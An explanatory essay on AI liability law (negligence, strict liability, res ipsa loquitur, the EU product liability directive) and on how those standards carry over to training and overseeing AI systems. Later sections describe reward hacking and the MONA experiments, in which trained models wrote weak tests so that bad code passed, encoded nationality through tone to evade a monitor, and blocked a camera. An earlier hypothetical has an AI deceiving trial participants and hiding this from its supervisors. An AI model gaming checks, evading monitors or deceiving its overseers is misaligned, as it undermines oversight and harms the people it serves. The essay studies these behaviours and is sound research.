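| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for everyone, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. A negligence rule that requires the advanced programme would lead the developer to adopt it, because complying costs $50 million, less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, and the developer would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt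 either stronger programme, but on his own figures, fear of liability alone wouldn't be enough to make it adopt the comprehensive one.

A developer that has already caused a ruinous accident may become more reckless while it waits for judgment. With little left to lose, it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it.

### Punitive damages before a catastrophe

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests the system could easily have caused a disaster, courts would award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the injured person's loss.

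He imagines a system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each a $100,000 loss. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing an average of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

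Weil acknowledges that existing law is an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed ordinary compensation, but here they would be 200 times as large. State courts or legislatures could relax the malice or recklessness requirement, but the limits on size come partly from the US Constitution.

The jury's 0.2% figure would also be hard to establish. In the AXRP interview, Weil said he expected experts on each side to offer competing estimates. His proposal could work even if juries were imprecise, because developers respond to the average award they expect, but not if the juries' errors consistently favoured one side. The experiments on hindsight make it doubtful that juries would avoid such a bias, since jurors would already know that the system had failed.

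The incentive also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If only one in ten deployments this risky led to such a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion for developers to expect to pay $2 billion per deployment. That award might itself be too large for some developers to pay, since Weil said in the interview that, as he understood it, liability insurance tended to stop at about $10 billion. He accepts that his approach works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. He would also make developers buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous, so that they started paying for the risk as soon as they deployed a model.

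### What lawsuits reveal and discourage

Shavell proves his result from assumptions, and the examples about over-refusal, insolvency and punitive damages use invented figures. The data Ramakrishnan cites come from other industries. For instance, he quotes law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's account of how vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after legislation shielded American manufacturers from liability. This supports the worry that liability can suppress useful products. But it doesn't show that negligence would have done less damage than strict liability, because the legislation protected manufacturers from liability in general.

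Ramakrishnan describes Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's theory that negligence suits expose more about a company's conduct because claimants have to investigate what it did wrong. He also cites a study that found private lawyers' investigations had directly helped to start some car recalls. Several studies have found that litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputation than by making them pay. These findings suggest that the public may learn less when claimants can win without investigating.

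Ramakrishnan doesn't think this justifies making proof harder for people with strong claims, who would be paying for an investigation that mainly benefits others. Claimants have another reason to investigate, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. The allegations of rushed testing in the cases against OpenAI suggest that claimants respond to this incentive.

But liability can also discourage developers from investigating their own products. Suppose that after 10,000 conversations, the developer considers studying how many injuries the extra question would have prevented. The results could help eight users prove negligence claims worth $4 million. Under strict liability, evidence that the chatbot's replies had caused injuries could help all ten users recover $5 million. If the developer expects those claims to succeed anyway, the study is worthwhile because adding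 the question would prevent further claims, but if it expects users never to discover what went wrong, it may decide against the study.

This problem is familiar from litigation over toxic substances, but Ramakrishnan does not measure it among AI developers. He argues that strict liability would at best solve part of it, because evidence of fault could still increase damages, and evidence that a product caused harm would cost the company more.

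The same incentive could affect how a developer releases a model. If people use the model on the developer's own computers, the developer may have logs showing whether a criminal used it to plan a cyberattack. If people can download the model, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. A developer might therefore face fewer successful claims by allowing downloads, even though this is the riskier kind of release. Negligence partly offsets this incentive because a court could find the choice careless. Strict liability doesn't offset it in this way, because liability doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless.

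Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer causes harm and hasn't investigated or disclosed it, or hasn't hired independent experts to look for such risks. He doubts that these penalties would fully overcome the incentive to avoid finding out about risks. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, and to give independent inspectors the power to check that they have.

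## What each standard requires the judge to know

A developer that never studies its chatbot's mistakes leaves a court with less evidence about them. The missing evidence matters more under some standards than others, because negligence, product-defect law and strict liability depend on different facts. The table shows which facts a judge needs under each standard and when anyone could first know them.

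| Fact | Negligence | Product-defect law | Strict liability | When someone can know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing precaution or safer design, and its cost | Needed | Needed for the risk-utility test | Not needed | Before the output |
| How likely and how serious the harm looked | Needed | Needed for the risk-utility test | Not needed | Before the output |
| How safely the product should perform | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Before the output |
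| Whether the law covers the case | Needed (a duty of care) | Needed (a product) | Needed (a listed activity or product) | Before the output, if a court or legislature has already decided |
| The injured person's loss | Needed | Needed | Needed | Soon after the output, or years later |
| Whether the output led to the loss | Needed | Needed | Needed | Soon after the output, or years later |
| Whether the precaution or safer design would have prevented the loss | Needed | Usually needed | Not needed | Often only at trial, and sometimes never |

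Strict liability requires the judge to know the fewest facts, but the judge can't apply it until someone has suffered a loss. Lior points out that some harm involving AI, for example from gene editing, could stay hidden for years. Most of the extra facts that negligence requires already exist when the chatbot replies, but they may be harder to get because the developer holds any test results.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin fear that negligence trials over AI would become expensive arguments about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan, who discusses their work on self-driving cars, replies that courts could look at what they already consider in ordinary car design cases: the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall fatality rate.

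Even under strict liability, a judge deciding whether the reply led to Daniel's injury has to choose what to compare it with. Suppose he would have stayed at home if he had never used the chatbot. The reply then made no difference compared with no reply, but it harmed him compared with a correct one. Choosing the correct reply as the comparison brings back some of the inquiry into what the chatbot should have said.

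### Proving that carelessness caused the injury

In negligence, the judge asks whether Daniel would still have been harmed if the developer had taken the missing precaution. Scholars sometimes call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation" because the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury.

The extra question would have prevented eight of the ten injuries, but under negligence the developer owes exactly $4 million only if a court can tell which eight. If the question was whether the user had a rash, a photograph from that week might show the answer. If it was how a pain felt, the court would have little evidence except each user's memory, and by then the users would know which answer helped their case.

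A judge who can't tell which of the ten people the question would have saved knows only that it had an 80% chance of saving each of them. Claimants only have to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused their harm, so all ten win, and the developer pays $5 million for carelessness that did $4 million of damage. If the question would have saved only four of the ten, the chance for each claimant would be 40%, so all of them would lose and the developer would pay nothing for $2 million of damage.

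A court could avoid both results by awarding each person a share of their loss equal to that probability. Ten awards of $400,000 add up to the correct $4 million, although eight people would get less than they lost and two would get money for injuries that would have happened anyway. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of recovery. The House of Lords refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

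Gabriel Weil treats the difficulty of proving causation as a reason for strict liability. If a developer carelessly skips a round of safety tests, an injured user suing for negligence has to show that the tests would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. That may be impossible when nobody understands why the model failed. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. For example, when a company fails to warn about a danger, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning.

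In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a court may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court made the defendant pay full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the crewman.

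These cases counter Weil's claim that victims will be unable to recover damages, but they also make negligence less precise. Under Calabresi's rule, all ten injured users might win even if asking the question would have prevented only four of the injuries. The developer would then pay $5 million, though asking would have prevented only $2 million of the harm.

Under strict liability, judges might still consider whether the developer was careless. When a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, the evidence about the chatbot's role may be very unclear. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would quietly continue to consider how badly the developer had behaved, or would dismiss more claims for lack of causation, though he calls the second speculative.

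Under any of these standards, the injured person also has to identify whose system caused the harm. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES couldn't tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let her seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Lior would extend this approach to AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their systems are similar. But courts have rarely used it outside the DES cases, partly because it suits interchangeable products. Chatbots can differ in the behavior that led to the harm. If one developer's chatbot asks the extra question and another's doesn't, dividing the blame by market share would be unfair to the careful developer.

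### When the accident itself is evidence

A court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what had made it fall, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Gladys Escola's exploding bottle supported a similar inference.

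Ramakrishnan describes two American versions of the test. Under the Second Restatement, a claimant can rely on the defendant's exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Under the Third Restatement, the question is whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position are negligent. He prefers the newer version for AI, because a developer's control over a model does little to show whether the developer was careless.

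The running example shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose half of all medical assistants ask the extra question, the other half don't, and each group answers 10,000 people with Daniel's symptoms.

| | Injured | Unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that leave out the question | 10 | 9,990 |
| Assistants that ask it | 2 | 9,998 |

A judge who doesn't know what happened to the user should put the chance that the assistant left out the question at 50%. If the user was injured, the chance rises to 10 in 12, or about 83%. If the user is fine, it falls to 9,990 in 19,988, or 49.98%. A bad result can therefore be strong evidence of carelessness. A good result is such weak evidence of care that about 2,000 of an assistant's users would have to come through unharmed to offset the evidence from one injury.

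Good results are weak evidence of care here because nearly everyone with these symptoms recovers whatever the assistant tells them. They would be more informative if careless advice usually hurt people. Suppose half of all mushroom guides are careless and lead to poisoning in nine users out of ten, while the careful ones lead to none. If a user felt fine after the meal, the chance that their guide was careless would fall from 50% to about 9%.

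The 83% figure also depends on how common carelessness is. Ten injuries happen without the question for every two that happen with it, so an injury multiplies the odds that the assistant left out the question by five. If only one assistant in 100 left it out, an injury would raise the chance from 1% to just under 5%. After an injury, an omission is more likely than not only if more than one assistant in six leaves out the question. A judge relying on this inference therefore needs a rough idea of how many developers are careless, and it's possible that nobody has measured this.

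Daniel's transcript would prove that the chatbot left out the question, so he wouldn't need the inference for that. The inference is more useful for showing carelessness that a conversation can't reveal, such as skipped safety tests. Using an injury as evidence in this way isn't hindsight bias.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan wants courts to make a similar inference from what he calls a behavioural malfunction. In one of his examples, a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. In another, it agrees with a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and the user kills her.

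He expects that people harmed this way could usually find evidence of the developer's carelessness. But the search costs money, and the uncertainty reduces what a developer will offer to settle. Independent experts may also be hard to find. Many people who understand the most advanced models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in those companies, while outside testing organisations rely on developers for access.

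In the weaker form of his rule, a clear malfunction is enough to put the claim before a jury. Even without expert testimony, the jurors may find the developer careless, but they don't have to. In the stronger form, they must find the developer careless unless it proves that it probably took reasonable care. The difference matters most when jurors are undecided, because the claimant then loses under the weaker form and wins under the stronger one. Under either form, a developer that convinces the jury it was careful owes nothing, whereas it might still be liable under the product rule that Geistfeld criticises.

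Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. The model might do something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as fraud. It might violate a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. Or it might go against the developer's specific intentions for its behaviour. He would also accept leaving the term undefined at first, as American courts largely did with "defect".

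These definitions fit outrageous failures better than understandable mistakes. Ramakrishnan similarly distinguishes, in discussing strict liability, between invented medical information and a plausible but wrong diagnosis like Daniel's. Even a chatbot that asks every question worth asking tells two people with the dangerous illness to rest, so jurors who knew only that the advice had turned out badly would have little reason to infer carelessness. Daniel would have a strong case if he could also show them the question the chatbot failed to ask and how many cases that question catches. But he would then be proving breach in the ordinary way and would not need the malfunction rule.

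Even a shocking failure may not show that the developer was careless. Suppose careful developers' chatbots encourage a user to commit suicide once in 10 million conversations, and careless developers' chatbots do so a hundred times as often. If careful developers handle 99% of all conversations, they account for about half of these failures. That is a good reason to let a jury hear the case, but a weaker reason to presume that the developer was careless. The best argument for the presumption is that a careful developer should have records of its tests and safeguards, while the injured person may have only the conversation.

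### Disclosure and presumptions in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with the same shortage of evidence. Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Daniel could ask for the developer's figures on missed illnesses. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also make the developer present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help if the figures were spread across millions of conversation logs. The developer can make a similar request, perhaps for Daniel's medical records, if it shows it needs the evidence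 for its defence.

Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if any of the following is true:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The malfunction presumption resembles the stronger form of Ramakrishnan's rule because the manufacturer has to disprove what the court presumes, but here the court presumes a defect rather than carelessness. A developer with records of excellent testing could win under Ramakrishnan's rule, but in Europe those records wouldn't be enough by themselves if the chatbot lacked the safety people were entitled to expect.

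Article 10 also helps with the problem of telling the eight users whose illness the question would have caught from the two whose illness it wouldn't. Once a claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If a court accepted that the missing question was a product defect, a missed illness would be typical of it, so the presumption would apply to all ten injured users. The developer could rebut it for the two, but only if it could work out who they were. Otherwise, it would probably owe all ten users a total of $5 million.

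The presumption would be harder to apply if the question would have caught only four of the ten. The injuries would still be typical of the defect, but the developer could argue that in each case the question probably wouldn't have helped. The directive doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to rebut a presumption, so national courts may disagree about whether such statistics are enough.

Some claimants face excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. If they show that the defect or link is "likely", the court must also presume it. Where the ordinary standard of proof is "more likely than not", this presumption will help claimants only if "likely" means something less. It should help them more in countries such as Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be firmly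 convinced of a fact.

This presumption could matter most when a developer hasn't investigated its own product. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so a developer that never measured how many illnesses its chatbot missed could comply fully with Article 9 without providing any figures. The court then couldn't presume a defect for failure to disclose. Daniel could argue that the missing figures made his case excessively difficult to prove, but he would still need other evidence that a defect was likely, such as a doctor's testimony about what the extra question would have revealed.

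## What carries over from courts to standards for AI outputs

A court that hears Daniel's claim decides whether he or the developer bears his loss. People who judge AI outputs usually want the verdict for something other than compensation. A developer may use it as a label in training, a user may need it to decide whether to approve a proposed action, and a safety team may need it to decide whether to withdraw a model.

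The most serious objection to borrowing from liability law is that judges developed negligence and strict liability for human defendants, who have money and fear losing it, and for injured people who want to be paid. Many of the rules make sense only for deciding who owes whom money, and how much. A reviewer reading transcripts doesn't need the thin-skull rule, which determines how much a defendant owes, or the requirement of damage, which stops people who lost nothing from collecting.

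The reply is that the law's distinctions hold without its remedies. Whether anyone could have known that Daniel's symptoms were dangerous depends on the information available, even if $500,000 is at stake. But this reply works much better for negligence than for strict liability. Without damages, a reviewer can still apply negligence's test of breach to a conversation. Strict liability, however, exists mainly to shift a loss without blaming anyone. Without the payment, all that remains is a bad mark for a bad result, which is a kind of blame.

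### One rule for the system and another for the loss

A legal system can use one rule to tell the public how to behave and a different one to tell officials how to judge what people have done. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen called the first a conduct rule and the second a decision rule. He imagined a society in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only its own rules.

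His main example was duress, the defence for someone who commits a crime because of a serious threat. If everyone knew about the defence, some people might give in to threats they could have resisted. In the imagined society, the public hears only "don't commit crimes", while judges also hear that they should excuse a person who couldn't fairly have been expected to resist.

The conduct rule could require the chatbot to ask the extra question and advise rest if the answer is reassuring. The decision rule could require the developer to pay compensation for every dangerous illness the chatbot misses. The developer would then compensate the two users whose illnesses were missed, without changing the chatbot's advice to anyone else.

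Dan-Cohen was writing about criminal law, where keeping the rules apart means keeping the public ignorant of part of the law, which is hard to defend in a free society. A developer doesn't need secrecy, because it can publish both rules and leave compensation payments out of the chatbot's training.

However, the developer knows both the conduct rule and the rule for allocating losses, and it writes the conduct rule. If the payments worry it enough, it may change that rule so that the model sends everyone to a clinic. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals (OpenAI, 2025). That is an ordinary aim for a business, but it means the rule for allocating losses can influence the model's advice.

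### The conduct rules developers have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Claude usually can't check who is writing, so for requests that could be dangerous, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can help with others even if most senders mean harm, because the harm would be small or the benefits large.

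This is close to the Hand formula, with the share of dangerous senders as the probability and the value lost by refusing as the burden. Suppose one sender in a million would use an answer to cause $10 billion of harm. The expected loss per answer is $10,000, and few answers are worth that much. If six senders in ten would use another answer to cause $5 of harm each, the expected loss is $3, so a modest benefit to the other four would justify answering.

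The exercise also treats Ruth and Daniel identically, because both are among the people who might send those words. A negligence court would usually start from one injured person and ask what the defendant should have done for them, whereas Anthropic's exercise starts from everyone who might ask. That suits a system that gives similar replies to thousands of people, but it requires Claude to imagine who those people are. If Claude guesses that one in a million people with Daniel's symptoms is seriously ill, when the true figure is one in a thousand, it will choose the wrong policy even if it reasons carefully. A developer with access to medical studies or its own records could correct the guess.

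*Claude’s new constitution* explains that Anthropic wrote the document both as a statement of ideals and as training material. The company wants Claude to understand the reasons for its behaviour so that it can use judgement in new situations. Rane describes a similar choice in law between rules, such as a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving too fast in bad weather. Rules are easier to apply, but standards can cover situations that nobody listed.

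OpenAI also considers the whole population of users. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, it said it would impose rules that nobody can override only when they were necessary for the broad range of developers and users. It revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

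Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. This standard is ex ante, so if the user sends the email despite the warning and loses a friend, the model has still behaved as OpenAI intended.

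Publishing a standard doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. According to CNA, OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the revision. *SpecEval* (2025) presents a way to check. In its main analysis, each model answers prompts and then judges its own answers against its developer's specification. A model may overlook its own errors, so the researchers also tried models from other companies as judges. Either way, the audit can find a bad answer before it hurts anyone.

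### Training on what someone could foresee

Unlike a payment to Daniel, a training label changes what the chatbot tells later users. If the developer marks the reply Daniel received as bad because he was injured, training will make the chatbot less likely to give that reply to anyone with the same symptoms, including the thousands of people like Ruth whom it helped.

With enough labels, luck averages out. Suppose the developer scores every reply by its full cost, counting clinic bills as well as injuries. Over 10,000 conversations, asking the extra question costs about $103 per conversation and leaving it out costs $500, so asking scores much better. But in a batch of 100 conversations, a chatbot that never asks has a 90% chance of injuring nobody. It would then usually look better than one that asks, because it sends nobody to a clinic.

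Even with averaging, a system may learn to improve the measured result instead of the real one. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a model so that it earns higher scores. If the score depends on how many users report an injury, a chatbot might learn to discourage users from reporting injuries. Researchers call this reward hacking. A human defendant can hide evidence too, but a training process tries thousands of variations and reinforces whatever scores well, even if nobody intended to cheat.

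In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to systems that pursue goals of their own. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its human overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. The overseer may care about consequences, but consequences affect the agent's choice only through the overseer's judgement of the action.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise

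reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

so an early step can earn credit by making later scores easier to obtain. MONA instead maximises

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can use expert ratings, another AI system or even a long research project to make the estimate. The overseer shouldn't use the observed results of the agent's own action.

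The researchers compared the two methods in three settings designed to tempt a model to cheat, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were so easy that its bad code passed them. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

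In the loan experiment, which was about hidden reasoning, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressing doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's didn't, because it wasn't using nationality.

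In the last setting, a simple simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both into the hole and scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the researchers wanted.

Another test matters most for choosing between judging by foresight and judging by results. The researchers kept MONA's short-sighted training in the loan task, but a rewritten application now earned approval if a separate, unchanging model used it to make the right loan decision. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its rewrites. Training one step at a time wasn't enough to prevent cheating while the overseer's approval still depended on results.

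The court in *Roe* ignored later knowledge because judging the hospital by it would have been unfair. MONA excludes results for a different reason. Rewarding them gives the system something to manipulate, and that would be true even if every result were a fair measure of care.

The evidence comes from small, artificial tasks, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. MONA's main drawback is that an overseer won't approve a good idea that looks bad. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. Similarly, a chatbot trained on results might discover that an odd question about sleep catches the two cases the extra question misses, but an overseer who saw no point in the odd question would never reward it.

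MONA also doesn't stop a single reply from winning approval by flattering the overseer. Liang and colleagues suggest showing overseers a simulation of a reply's outcome before they rate it, which could reveal that pleasant advice leads to a bad result. Farquhar and colleagues think this use of hindsight is riskier for very capable future systems and would look for other ways to reduce flattery.

For the medical chatbot, a sensible compromise is to give raters reliable figures on how often these symptoms are dangerous, without telling them what happened to Daniel. Hospital figures would be better than reports from the chatbot's users, because the chatbot can influence what its users report.

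### Approving an action before it happens

An outcome-based standard can't help someone decide whether to let an AI agent act, because the result isn't known until afterward. Foreseeability and the Hand formula can be applied beforehand. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for help cleaning up their desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. Answering "Do you want me to delete these?" would take the user a few seconds, while the loss could be years of work. Deleting without asking is equally careless whether or not the user has a backup.

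Agents must do more than take reasonable care, however. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 revision in which a model has $4,000 and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. The model must not exceed those limits even if doing so would serve the user's interests. A court applying negligence might think it reasonable to spend $4,050 on a much safer connection. OpenAI's rule is about whether the model has permission, a question that neither negligence nor strict liability was designed to settle.

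In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, even though the lie might work and would probably hurt nobody badly. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay.

Contract law offers a way to interpret "by any means". Rane describes a case in which a teenager sued Pepsi because a commercial seemed to offer a Harrier fighter jet in exchange for reward points. The court held that no objective person could have taken the offer seriously. An agent can interpret instructions the same way, as a reasonable listener would understand them. Few listeners would take "by any means" as permission to commit fraud.

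*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people the agents work for tell them not to. Otherwise, someone could use an agent as a perfectly loyal henchman. The paper also argues that the law could impose duties on agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. An agent could then have a duty not to break into a computer even though it has no money to pay damages.

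Their proposal works best for clear prohibitions, such as those against hacking and fraud. A duty to take reasonable care is harder to follow, because the agent still has to estimate risks and burdens for itself. Strict liability gives even a perfectly law-abiding agent almost no guidance, because a rule like the one for blasting only determines who must pay for the harm.

Legal methods may be useful even where no law applies. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Noam Kolt and colleagues propose research on AI systems that comply with legal rules and on using methods of legal interpretation to guide how systems reason. A method for reading a vague statute could help a model interpret a vague instruction in its developer's specification. Researchers can test whether models apply such methods consistently, which a persuasive legal explanation wouldn't be enough to prove.

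### Deciding whether to withdraw a model

A developer should give results more weight when deciding whether to keep offering a model. When the chatbot asks the extra question, the developer expects about two injuries in 10,000 of these conversations. Ten injuries would be a good reason to suspend the chatbot's medical advice and investigate, even if nobody had been careless and every transcript looked sensible.

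In making the decision, a safety team also has to consider the people the chatbot helped, which a court deciding one claim doesn't have to do. The two users whose illness the chatbot missed might sue, but the eight it sent to a clinic in time have no reason to, so a court would never hear from them. If the developer withdrew the chatbot and all ten stayed at home, eight more people would be injured.

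Reviewers can also find a problem early by reading harmless conversations. If a chatbot never asks the extra question, a reviewer who knows the question is worth asking will notice that it is missing from every transcript, and the developer can add it before an injured user sues.
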